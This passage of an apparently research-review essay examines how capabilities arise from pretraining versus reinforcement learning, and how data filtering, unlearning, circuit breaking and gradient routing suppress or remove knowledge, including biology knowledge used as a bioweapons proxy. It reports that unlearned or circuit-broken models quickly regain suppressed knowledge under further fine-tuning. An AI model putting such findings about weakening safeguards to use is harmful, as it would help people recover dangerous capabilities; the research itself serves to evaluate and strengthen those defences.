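Here $R$ is pass@1 after reinforcement learning with compute $C$. The first term, $f(L)$, is the score predicted from the pretraining loss $L$ at a fixed reference compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The factor $g(N,T)$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in $C$, and it depends on the number of parameters $N$ and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens $T$.

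When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model (680 million parameters), a more realistic test of extrapolation, the error was nearly 5 points.

Such accurate predictions show that better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive, but they don't show that pretraining accounts for nearly all of a model's final ability. Two models could both score 0% before reinforcement learning and reach 20% and 40% after it, and their pretraining losses could still predict which would score higher. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found something similar within post-training. Several measurements of a 7-billion-parameter chess model after fine-tuning predicted how well it would play after reinforcement learning.

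In Shen and colleagues' larger models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16, which more pretraining was often better at raising. To see why, they tracked how reinforcement learning changed the probability of each legal move. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured.

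One of the hardest puzzles shows both effects. The pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move became the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

Shen and colleagues describe such correct moves as nearly absent before reinforcement learning. But the cut-off is 5%, and a move with a probability just under that would almost certainly turn up in 128 attempts, so many of these discoveries could be ordinary elicitation. A test of uniform sharpening, in which every move's probability is raised to the same power and rescaled, gives better evidence that something more complicated happened. For one model with 50 million parameters, the best single power explained only about 17% of the change.

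The increase in wrong moves also departs from the reweighting formula, under which wrong answers can only lose probability. But the formula describes the prompts used in training, and these puzzles were new to the model. What it learned from other puzzles evidently made it more likely to choose wrong moves on some of the new ones.

To check whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text. They took 14 versions of the model, saved at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and put each through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher final score, and models with more pretraining improved faster. This is encouraging, but all 14 versions came from one training run, and the researchers checked only the scaling pattern,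 not whether easy and hard problems change in different ways.

### Why the credit has no unique division

These experiments can show that a stage mattered, but they usually can't determine what percentage of the result came from it. Zhang and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to models whose pretraining contained different amounts of the hardest problems, those with 8 to 10 operations. When these problems made up 20% of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With much more thorough pretraining, it added only a little. The contribution of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the pretraining.

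Let $p$ be 1 if pretraining included some short school problems and 0 if it didn't, and let $r$ be 1 if reinforcement learning included school problems. Any set of four results fits the equation

$$S(p,r)=s_0+ap+br+c\,pr.$$

If $c$ is zero, pretraining contributes $a$ and reinforcement learning contributes $b$, so the attribution is unambiguous. Otherwise, $c$ points appear only when both are present. Suppose the model scores 0 with neither, 4 with only the pretraining exposure, 0 with only the reinforcement learning and 80 with both. These numbers are invented but resemble the school experiments. Then $a=4$, $b=0$ and $c=76$, and there are several reasonable ways to divide the 76 points between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

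| Way of assigning credit | Pretraining exposure | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Points added, in the order of training | 4 | 76 |
| Points lost if one ingredient is removed | 80 | 76 |
| Average over both possible orders | 42 | 38 |

In the first row, reinforcement learning accounts for 95% of the result. In the second, the stages' effects add up to 156 points, although the total is only 80. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) takes the second row's approach. It defines a stage's effect as how the model's behaviour would have differed without that stage's updates, and offers a way to estimate this without retraining. This definition is clear and useful, but the effects of different stages don't have to add up to the whole.

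The third row uses the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The shares always sum to the total gain, but the method treats the stages as if they could have come in either order, and the shares depend on how the stages are counted. If success needed all three of pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning, each would get a third. If the first two were counted as one stage, the share for everything before reinforcement learning would fall from two thirds to a half.

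Whether two ingredients interact at all can depend on the scale used to measure success. If the success rate is 0.5% with neither ingredient, 5% with either one alone and 50% with both, then whichever is added second seems to contribute ten times as many percentage points as the first. On a logarithmic scale, the two contribute equally, because each multiplies the rate by ten.

The chess equation has the same ambiguity. The term $f(L)$ is the score after the reference amount of reinforcement learning, not the part due to pretraining alone, so a different reference would move points from one term to the other. The second term is an interaction, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on pretraining by one that depends on reinforcement learning. In Shen and colleagues' fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning by a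 little under 2 points.

When training stages interact, no single share of a model's capability can be credited to pretraining. This is a problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which credits pretraining with "nearly all" of it. The effect of a particular change, such as adding 1% of school problems to pretraining while keeping everything else the same, can still be measured.

### From small models to large ones

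The control that makes these experiments persuasive also makes their models unlike ordinary language models. Zhang and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and was trained only on arithmetic problems and their solutions, so its task never involves working out what a user wants. Shen and colleagues' chess models use only 81 tokens, and each of their puzzles has one correct solution that a program can check. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models, and note that the trends may change above 1 billion parameters.

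A large model trained on broad data may have many partial routes to a solution, so its edge of competence could be broader and harder to find. Its training data may also include at least a few examples of nearly every setting, so a complete absence of exposure would be rare. The general finding that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on earlier training seems likely to hold for large models, but the 1% figure and the best division of a budget seem much less likely to.

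Larger controlled experiments may become practical. *Train Once, Answer All* describes running ten pretraining experiments at once within single models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with little effect on overall performance. This saves a lot of compute if the experiments don't interfere with one another, but studying interactions between training stages would still require separate training runs for the later stages.

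More importantly, neither study trains a model to refuse or hide anything. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing a constraint when they reward correct intermediate steps, which discourages shortcuts. They report that this reward improved pass@1 by 4–5% on long problems. *Reproduction logbook* finds in the released tables that pass@128 on such problems fell from 42.8% to 3.1% with one version of the reward and to 0.7% with another. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the effect of even this mild constraint is uncertain.

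Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school problems alone left the model's performance on zoo problems stable, so training on one subject needn't damage another. But refusal training deliberately discourages a behaviour, and it could weaken the underlying skill as well as the tendency to use it. A direct test would teach a skill to some models in pretraining and withhold it from others, then train half of each group to refuse to use it. If a little further training restored the skill in the models that had once learned it, but took much longer to teach it to those that had never learned it, that would show that the refusal training had left most of the skill intact.

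## Experiments that filter the training data

Studies of data filtering come close to that experiment, although most of them suppress the subject by methods other than refusal training.

A data filter is an unusual constraint because it removes the text from which a model would have learned a capability, rather than restraining a capability the model already has, as refusal training does. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model scores 70% on a chemistry test after training on all the available text, and 30% after training on the same text without the chemistry. The 40-point difference is both the effect of the constraint and the part of the capability that emerged from the removed documents. Constraint and emergence are the same process here, so there is no hidden capability to uncover.

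Researchers can still isolate the effect if they use the same architecture for both models, train them on the same number of tokens and give them the same tests. As with the small-model experiments, the result applies only to one change in one corpus. If the remaining text had been different, the filtered model might have learned more chemistry from recipes and news reports.

### Keeping a model ignorant of one subject

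In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning certain facts about biology that are fairly harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of pretraining documents pass. A small classifier then checks the other 8% or so and removes those it classifies as being about the subject. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing used for training.

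Of the two filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested most, only one had its data filtered with the classifier, and only in mid-training. For pretraining, they removed every document the blocklist flagged from both models' data, which was 8.42% of documents. In mid-training, they removed 9.36% of documents for the model that used the blocklist alone and 4.96% for the model that used both stages. The filtering must also have removed a good deal of harmless text. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models.

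The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Knowledge of the removed subject was harder to measure, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option test. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

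Chen and colleagues did not establish how much removed knowledge further training could restore. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best available post-training methods. The researchers point out that the test was short, at about 0.05% of the tokens used in the original training.

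The researchers also trained the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to the subject, a gentler test that gives better evidence about what was already in them. Models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a network's internal response to a subject, quickly regained their knowledge of it. The text could hardly have taught them the missing facts, so the facts must have been in the network all along. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject from the same text.

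### Missing facts and intact skills

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Filtering had kept them from learning the facts, but they could still read a passage and find an answer in it, a skill that a model can learn from text on any subject.

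Circuit breaking had nearly the opposite effect. It left the facts in the network but made the models worse at using information on the subject, even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking are therefore complementary, and O'Brien and colleagues found that combining them protected better against several kinds of attack.

Whether a filtered model has the capability therefore depends on whether it can look things up. But the open-book questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so they test reading comprehension. They show little about whether a filtered model could use an unfamiliar paper to plan an experiment, which requires background knowledge that no single abstract contains.

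O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, and badly for propensities such as toxicity. This seems right for the extreme cases, because a model can't derive an obscure laboratory result from general reading but can be abusive using common words.

Many skills lie in between. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which uses many of the same skills as defending computers. It also asks whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless text. There is some reason to worry that they can, because the arithmetic models in the previous section solved longer problems than any they had trained on.

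### Filtering words instead of documents

Relevant knowledge often appears in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A developer who removes such passages by filtering out whole documents also loses a lot of useful text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared this with filtering individual tokens. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show measurable dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens, but training ignored its predictions of them. The other version also ignored those predictions, and replaced the tokens with a placeholder so that the model couldn't read them.

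In one experiment, researchers trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of the training tokens. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering individual tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents.

To express the damage, they use an *effective-compute slowdown*. Let $L(C)$ be the loss on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with compute $C$. If a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ has loss $\ell_f$, then

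$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{L^{-1}(\ell_f)}.$$

The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering that used placeholders.

Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to one about 84 times smaller, with about 21 million. That is smaller than any model in their series, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the sizes they trained.

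The ratio also magnifies differences in loss. If loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$ (an exponent chosen only for illustration), a 30-fold slowdown would mean about 19% higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown about 56% higher. The ratio compares training runs that start from scratch, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that teaching the model medicine later would take 7,000 times as much computing.

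Tests that don't rely on loss support the same conclusion. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford also found that token filtering made the models' answers to common health questions at least ten times less likely to be correct. One model listed a red eye as a cause of a red eye, and another called bone cysts a type of bacteria. These were clearly failed attempts to answer, which is what we should expect from a model that lacks a capability.

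### Why larger models lose more

The slowdown grew with model size. Filtered models still get better at medical text as they get larger, but unfiltered models improve faster. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening gap in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's progress in any subject comes mostly from learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further progress depends on text about the subject.

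Their numbers look much smaller than Rathi and Radford's because they define the comparison differently. They measure the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size had completed when it reached the filtered model's loss. In an experiment with short children's stories, filtering out a topic gave a fraction of about 0.65, equivalent to a 1.5-fold slowdown. The subject and the data also differ, so the gap between 1.5 and 7,000 doesn't show that one filter was thousands of times better.

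The pattern also holds outside language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained pairs of models on protein sequences, one with viral proteins included and one without. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

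Filtering was much less durable here. A modest amount of further training on the removed material restored nearly all the lost performance at every size. Since protein sequences are largely public, a filter on the training data can't keep them from anyone who downloads the model.

Imperfect filters could become a bigger problem with scale, because larger models learn more from each example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was highly sensitive to labelling errors, but that a poor classifier could still work well if they set it to remove more text and trained for long enough.

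### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Removing knowledge could make a model harder to control, since the model may need to know something about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Earlier studies by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues support this worry. They found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond well to it.

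Rathi and Radford found something different for medicine. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

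Rathi and Radford explain that to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder because toxic remarks mostly use words that the model has also seen in harmless settings. This could also explain the result for the document-filtered model, which had still seen many medical words in documents that passed the filter, but they didn't test that directly.

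The filtered models also had a weakness that the explanation predicts. Simple classifiers that read these models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as in the unfiltered model, but the classifiers did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

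### Unlearning, and learning in a removable place

*Unlearning* tries to remove a capability after training. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the finished model so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled activity inside the network. This takes far less compute than retraining on filtered data, but the model's knowledge of the subject is already mixed with everything else it has learned. If fine-tuning often changes existing capabilities only superficially, unlearning may mostly hide the knowledge.

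*Gradient routing* works during training instead. It lets the model learn the subject but controls which parameters the relevant examples can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched that part off so that the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles could update all the parameters. After training, the researchers deleted the reserved part.

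This is the closest anyone has come to building a model in which a capability and its constraint are separate. The full model has the capability, and deleting the reserved parameters applies the constraint. Roland and colleagues built a version with removable modules for several subjects. Gradually raising a module's influence from zero to full strength restored the model's performance on that subject and left its other performance unchanged.

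Gradient routing can also work better than filtering when labels are bad. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the part reserved for Spanish, the remaining model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved part had specialised in Spanish, it apparently absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories. Filtering lacks this protection because any document it misses trains the model as usual. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half their data, filtered models did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, while modular models did as well as one 60% of the way through.

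Shilov and colleagues tested whether the models really lacked knowledge of biology by training them further on a mixture that included it and counting the steps each model took to reach the level of an ordinary one. The unlearned model took 50 steps. Models trained on filtered data took 325 or 350, depending on how strict the filter was, and the routed model took 350. This suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge, while filtering and routing had left the model without it.

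The routed model was slightly worse on other subjects, and a generally weaker model might also learn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by stopping the training of filtered models early, when they were as weak as the routed model. In the later stages of retraining, the routed model behaved much like the one trained with the less strict filter. Some of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from being a worse model, but that would not explain the large gap between it and the unlearned model.

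### What the speed of relearning can show

Relearning speed is useful because a model's ordinary behaviour can be a very poor guide to what it has learned. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took a model that had learned a subject and trained it to imitate one that never had, until their outputs were nearly identical. When both were then trained on the subject, the first model learned it significantly faster.

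Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the method on models whose contents were known, using the birth cities of invented people as the facts. One model learned these facts and another never saw them. Others learned them and then went through unlearning that could change only the upper layers, which left the facts intact lower down. Kaleem retrained the models on half of the people targeted for unlearning and tested the models on the other half. Learning that one invented person was born in Oslo doesn't help a model guess where another was born. Any improvement beyond that of a model that never learned the facts must therefore come from knowledge already in the network.

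Kaleem summarised each comparison as the chance that a fact would score higher in a suppressed model than in the never-taught one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Ordinary questions gave 0.51 to 0.58. Relearning gave 0.65 to 0.80, which is much better but still far from reliable for a single fact. The size of the gain from relearning was also a poor gauge of how much knowledge remained, since it varied more than twofold among the suppressed models even though all of them still held the facts in their lower layers.

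Most filtering studies use a weaker test. They retrain a model on a subject and measure its loss on more text about that subject, which doesn't separate recovered knowledge from new learning. Fast relearning could then mean that the subject was easy to learn.

Slow relearning is even harder to interpret. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, but every 50 steps they used some of those documents to adjust the model so that it predicted them less well. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much further training on medicine as one trained on filtered data alone. The second model had never been trained on the removed documents, so the first model's extra resistance must come from something other than a lack of medical knowledge, perhaps from how the network organises related knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi leave the cause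 open.

The table gives the amount of further training on the removed subject that brought each model level with an unfiltered one.

| Study | Treatment | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million |
| | Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Gradient routing | 92 million |
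| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| | Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| | Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The effect of document filtering lasted for 85 million tokens of further training in one study and 100,000 in the other, so no fixed number of tokens can separate an absent capability from a suppressed one. Part of the difference probably comes from the text used. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia throughout. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on web pages and then used medical journal articles, so their filtered models could lower their loss by learning how journals are written. The unfiltered model that set the target loss did not get this further training on journal articles, so a filtered model could match its loss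 while knowing less medicine.

The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering withstood retraining only 1.5 times as long as unlearning, while token filtering with placeholders withstood it 13 times as long. The unlearned model started with by far the highest loss on medical text but recovered soonest, so a bad score before retraining is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that recovery after unlearning can depend more on the sentence structure of the new text than on its topic. A model that seems to have lost a subject in one test may therefore recover it quickly in another.

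Even the trend with model size depends on the unit used to measure recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed new training equal to a smaller share of their original training to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grew with size. Rathi and Radford had given larger models more pretraining data, so the same number of new tokens was a smaller share of it, while Maiwald and colleagues had given every model the same amount.

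Other measurements can help, although they don't always agree with relearning speed. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge is in an unlearned model. Models with higher values tended to recover in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70), but the measure couldn't predict which facts would return. When Kaleem applied standard unlearning methods, classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never learned them, but the unlearned models still relearned the facts faster than that model learned them.

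Kaleem also found a sign of suppression that can be detected without retraining the model. If a model's training data never mentioned a person, nothing in its training would make it rank that person's real birthplace below other cities. Every unlearned model gave the correct city a far lower probability than the never-taught model did, which suggests that unlearning had trained the models to avoid the answer. The check requires access to a model's output probabilities and a matching model that never saw the facts, which usually doesn't exist for a released model.

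## Watching capabilities appear during training

The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. With an early checkpoint, researchers can compare a model with the same network before it learned a capability, a comparison that is usually unavailable for released models. They can also test a series of checkpoints to look for the point at which the capability appears. But the answer depends heavily on how they test, as an earlier dispute about models of different sizes showed.

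### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had suggested.

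If abilities really arrive like this, tests of small models give little warning of what larger ones will do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has $L$ steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently, and it earns credit only if every step is right. Then

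$$\text{accuracy}=p^{L}.$$

With ten steps, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from about 11% to 60%. The same increase earlier, from 0.5 to 0.65, raises accuracy only from 0.1% to 1.3%, which could easily look like no change on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs gave a smooth curve. When they added more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, relied on exact matching or multiple choice, which both give full marks or none.

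Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered the scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because many of the jumps occur on classification tasks, where there is no chain of steps whose success rates multiply. Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump there too, since a slight change in probabilities can change which option is most likely. However, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on two multiple-choice tests when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore probably explains many of the published jumps, but not all of them.

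### The luck of the starting point

Most studies of scale train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

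As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing failure followed by success, which looks like sudden emergence, and a 12% chance of seeing the ability disappear as the model grows. On this account, the jump in each model is real, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found that no run succeeded below a certain size, but most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum.

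A similar pattern appeared in a language model with half a billion parameters. Its last layers were reset at random 80 times, and each version was trained on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored 25% or more and the rest scored close to zero. Guessing would give 25%, so the low scorers were failing to produce valid answers. The two groups differed in whether they followed the answer format, which can also distort measurements of excess description length.

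In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same randomness within training runs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with many published checkpoints, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, though at different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

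This task requires only one correct token, so success doesn't depend on multiplying the probabilities of several tokens. Even so, the probability of that token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probabilities can rise steeply even when the network's internal scores change steadily, so the better evidence for a real change comes from inside the network.

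### What the earlier checkpoint lacked

Each of a transformer's many attention heads determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that solved a task and the one just before it, then ran the earlier checkpoint with some of the later one's attention patterns in place of its own. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. For example, when the right continuation of a sentence was "Mary", one head in the earlier checkpoint had put much of its weight on "John".

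This shows that the rest of the network was good enough and that attention was the missing part. It doesn't show that the earlier model had a hidden capability, because the attention patterns came from a model that could already do the task. The evidence is also narrow, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested, and the tasks are simple. The ability to handle different prompts for the same task emerged at different times, perhaps because the network learns how to copy a string separately from when to copy it.

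Their experiments on artificial data make the explanation more convincing, because the researchers knew the correct attention pattern in advance. In one, a network had to predict a row of cells, each of which depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right cells, it learned almost immediately. Networks learned the same rule unaided on short rows, so the difficulty was in finding the relevant cells in a long input.

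Some parts of a capability may be detectable before the capability itself works. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Induction relies on heads that look at the previous token, and these developed first in both Pythia and OLMo, an earlier series in the Olmo family. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the previous-token heads but not the capability, which the researchers detected in the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens. These checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when induction emerged.

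### Small blue circles

In those cases the earlier model lacked something, but the models in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* seem to have had everything they needed while still failing on ordinary prompts. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At first the models drew something closer to a combination they had seen. Some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did.

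The researchers also tried to get the image by exaggerating the prompt, asking for a stronger blue, and by adding or subtracting the components of the model's internal activity that corresponded to colour and size. Both methods started working at about step 6,000 in all five runs. This timing is the most persuasive part of the experiment, because if the interventions were supplying the capability themselves, they should have worked on earlier checkpoints too.

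In another test, Park and colleagues took the part of a fully trained model that processes prompts and put it into earlier checkpoints of the same model. The combined model started to produce small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other two methods. This suggests that the image-making part of the network was ready by then, and that later training taught the model to connect the prompt to it.

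The delay grew when the training prompts left out information. In a version with red and blue shapes, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles. Exaggerated prompts produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts failed in three of five runs even after 2,000. With photographs of celebrities, ordinary prompts did not produce women wearing hats within 2 million steps, although internal interventions began to do so at around 500,000.

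This is Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between competence and performance, observed during training. But the experiments use simple images and only a few concepts, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the same holds for generative models in general. There may be many more ways to prompt a language model to use a given ability, so a long delay of this kind could be less common in them.

### Fine-tuning the checkpoints

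For language models, Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to bring out abilities early. They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each one with a prompt containing a few worked examples, then again after fine-tuning on the task. They ordered the checkpoints by pretraining loss, $\ell$, and described the results with a line that is flat and then rises:

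$$\text{score}=A\max(E-\ell,0)+B.$$

Here $B$ is the score near chance, $A$ is the slope of the rise, and $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning raised $E$, so weaker models began to do better than chance. Fine-tuning on more data raised it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are constants. By reducing $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they could use models that still failed to predict when prompting alone would start to work. On MMLU and grade-school word problems, this gave accurate predictions for models trained with about four times as much computing. On two other tests, it worked only about twofold ahead.

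Changing the model's weights shifted the point of emergence on MMLU, even with the smallest type of adapter tested, but giving five worked examples instead of none did not, nor did training a short set of artificial prompt tokens. An evaluator who uses only prompts will therefore place the ability's emergence later than one who can also fine-tune.

Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a capability the model already has or speeds up a change still under way. For MMLU, the first seems more likely when the fine-tuning set is small, because a few hundred questions can hardly contain the facts needed to answer the others. The word problems are harder to interpret, since the examples can teach the model a method or bring out one it already has. Fine-tuning can also raise a score without doing either, since a model that always gives the most common answer in the training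 set gets 2.6% of the word problems right.

Some developers now track their models during training by briefly fine-tuning checkpoints. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that a mathematics score measured this way rose from 35.8% at the end of general pretraining to 74.1% at the end of mid-training. Most of the checkpoints went through the fine-tuning data twice, but the last went through it three times, so part of the increase may come from the extra fine-tuning.

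### Putting a date on emergence

Even without extra training, the form of the question can change when a capability seems to appear. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a language model's checkpoints on the same kind of factual knowledge in several ways. The model became competent at completing sentences by step 70,000, at ordinary multiple choice by step 99,000, and at negated multiple choice only by step 868,000. Someone who used only the negated questions would have concluded that the model needed more than twelve times as many training steps to acquire this knowledge as it actually did.

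Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, propose a definition that includes the method of elicitation. For a checkpoint $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$, they define its *reachability* as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\big].$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of training procedures that the researchers allow, $J$ is the score on the task, and $U$ is the randomness of training. A checkpoint's reachability is the best average score that any permitted procedure can achieve within the budget. Researchers can then date a capability to the first checkpoint whose reachability passes a chosen score.

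By definition, adding a procedure to $\mathcal{F}$ can never lower the reachability, so the date of emergence can only stay the same or move earlier. With no limit on the budget, the date would move back to the start of training, because a network with random parameters can also learn the task eventually. A claim about when a capability emerged is therefore incomplete unless it gives the method, the budget and the score that counts as success. It also helps to check that the same method fails on earlier checkpoints, as the interventions of Park and colleagues did.

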